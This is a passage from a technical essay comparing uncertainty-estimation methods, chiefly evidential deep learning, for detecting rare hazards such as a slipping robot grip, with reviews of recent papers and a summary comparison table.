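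They traced the epistemic pattern to how quickly the network learned each region. The penalty lowers ν in proportion to the prediction error, so ν falls furthest where errors are large during the first passes through the data. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore higher in regions the network learned slowly, which often, but not always, have little data.

This can help when the network has failed to learn a hazard. In another test, the true value was 1 inside a narrow interval and 0 elsewhere, with ten times as much noise on one side of the interval as on the other. The network fitted the narrow pulse poorly, and its epistemic uncertainty was high there. An ensemble can miss this kind of error, as it did on the rapidly oscillating curve described earlier. With the original loss, the noise also affected the epistemic estimate on one side. A corrected loss, which divides each error by the predicted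 width, made the estimate symmetrical.

The pulse was predictable from the input, unlike the jump in the grip example. Because the penalty on ν depends on the average absolute error, we can compare the grip with harmless actions:

| Action, 1,000 tries | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Harmless, scatter 0.1 | 0.080 |
| Grip with one jump | 0.090 |
| Harmless, scatter 0.33 | 0.26 |

One jump raises the pressure on ν by only about an eighth, but a harmless action with wider scatter more than triples it. If the epistemic estimate follows this pressure, the harmless action will look more uncertain than the dangerous one.

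An evidential network has one advantage over a Gaussian: its t-distribution gives extreme outcomes more probability. Meinert and colleagues found that α settled near 2, which means about four degrees of freedom. With a width of 0.1, such a network would give a movement beyond 5 units a probability of about 1 in 2 million. Even with α close to 1, which gives the fattest tails the method allows, the probability is only about 1 in 5,000. A harmless action with the same scatter would get the same estimate if the network fitted the same tails.

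### Uncertainty that does not vanish

Epistemic uncertainty should disappear as the data become unlimited. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a broad class of evidential classifiers it does not. These networks output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over the probabilities of the possible classes. Training pulls its parameters towards a fixed target,

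1 + p_c/λ for each class c

where p_c is the true probability of the class and λ is again the strength of a penalty in the loss. The amount of data does not appear in the target.

Suppose an engineer trains such a classifier to predict whether the grip will hold or slip, and slips have a probability of 0.001. With λ = 0.01, the target parameters are 100.9 for "hold" and 1.1 for "slip", so the network would predict a slip with probability 1.1/102, or about 1.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. With λ = 0.0001, it would predict 0.11 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. Training on a billion lifts instead of a million would not change either result, because the uncertainty depends on λ, which the engineer chose before training.

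Shen and colleagues confirmed this with real data. As they trained evidential classifiers on more examples, accuracy improved but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared an evidential network's uncertainty with how much an ordinary network's prediction varies when it is retrained on a fresh training set of the same size. They measured this variation in a simulation, where they could generate new data and retrain 100 times.

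The two differed substantially, both where there were training data and where there were none. Without a penalty, one type of evidential loss led to almost complete certainty even from limited data. Another type gave very different uncertainties when training was repeated on the same data. Adding a penalty made the results more stable, but it effectively fixed a total "uncertainty budget" for the training points, and the size of that budget depended on λ. None of the tested values of λ brought the uncertainty close to the reference.

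This reference suits ensembles that resample their data, because resampling imitates collecting new logs. Jürgens and colleagues call their choice pragmatic. For the grip, however, some new logs would contain a jump and others would not, and resampling one log without a jump cannot reproduce that variation.

### The case for a useful heuristic

Critics of evidential methods accept that these methods can work in practice. Meinert and colleagues argue that if a system hands the decision to a person when uncertainty is high, the exact uncertainty value matters less than whether it is high for the right inputs. They call such heuristics "actually still highly valuable", particularly because the network does not need examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Jürgens and colleagues note that recognising unfamiliar inputs requires only relative scores.

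This defence is reasonable for the ledge, where the robot can brake when its score is much higher than usual. It doesn't cover a choice between two grips, where the planner must weigh the probability of a loss of 10,000 against a gain of 4.

An evidential network may not be necessary even for the ledge. Meinert and colleagues tested the method on estimating depth from photographs of rooms and found that the epistemic score was almost the same as the width of the predicted distribution, which would normally count as noise. An ordinary network trained to predict a mean and a variance also gave higher variances for unfamiliar images. With longer training, it separated them from familiar images better but became less well calibrated.

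Shen and colleagues propose a way to restore the connection between uncertainty and data. An engineer trains several classifiers on different samples of the training set, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In image tests, this was among the best methods for recognising unfamiliar images and the network's own mistakes. The robot still needs only one network when it runs, but the engineer has to train all the others first, and the final network can't contain more information about a hazard than the classifiers it was trained to reproduce.

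Another repair addresses a problem in training. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) showed that evidential classifiers can stop learning from the examples least familiar to them. When the network outputs almost no evidence for any class, the gradient of the loss is also close to zero, so the example barely changes the weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, one such network reached only about 36 per cent accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary classifier.

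Pandey and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the loss that raises the evidence for the correct class when evidence is low. This could matter for rare hazards, since the network might otherwise learn almost nothing from a handful of unusual failures. However, they tested it only on classification and image restoration, and it does not make epistemic uncertainty shrink correctly with more data.

*Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues, 2026) uses evidential uncertainty to decide which experiences an agent should practise more often. Its network estimates the future reward of each action, not the next state. When the network's epistemic uncertainty about a transition exceeds a threshold, the agent stores that transition twice. The method regularly recalculates the threshold from recent scores, so it relies mainly on relative uncertainty,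 which is the use that the critics consider defensible.

The method had the highest average score on four of five simple arcade games, although its lead on one of them was well within the margin of error. It did worse than earlier methods on the fifth game and on two of four other small tasks.

The method's rule for duplicating transitions is counterproductive for hazards. The agent stores a second copy of a transition only if it earned a positive reward, so it never duplicates a harmful one. If this rule duplicated all 999 successful lifts but not the single jump, the jump's share of the stored data would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,999. Rajakrishnan and colleagues designed the rule to raise scores in games, where failure does no damage, so a designer concerned with hazards would have to change it.

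### The methods on the same three cases

The table compares the methods on the warehouse robot and the grip. E marks entries based on experiments, and D marks entries based on derivation. None of the experiments tested a random hazard as rare as the jump. The entries for outcome counts assume that the designer has named the hazard in advance and decided which situations to count together.

| Method | Never-visited input | Common input, no hazard yet | One jump in 1,000 tries | Computing cost |
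|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Moderate warning beyond the edge of the data (E, from cost predictors); little over small gaps (D) | No warning (D) | Almost none in the means; some in the spread of predicted variances if members resample (D) | Train and run about five networks |
| Gaussian process | Warning that depends on the length scale (D) | No warning (D) | No change with fixed settings (D) | Grows with the cube of the number of records |
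| Bayesian neural network | Warning if inference is accurate; a fast approximation missed a gap (E) | No warning (D) | Slight rise through the learned noise, for a Bayesian last layer (D) | From little more than one network to many networks or passes |
| Evidential network | Usually a warning beyond the data, on an arbitrary scale (E) | No warning specific to the hazard (D) | Slight rise, smaller than for harmless wide scatter (D) | One network, one pass |
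| Explicit outcome count | Probability of 1/2 everywhere, harmless or not (D) | 1/1,002, the same as for a harmless action (D) | 0.002, with a 90% interval of 0.0004 to 0.005 (D) | Two numbers for each group of situations |
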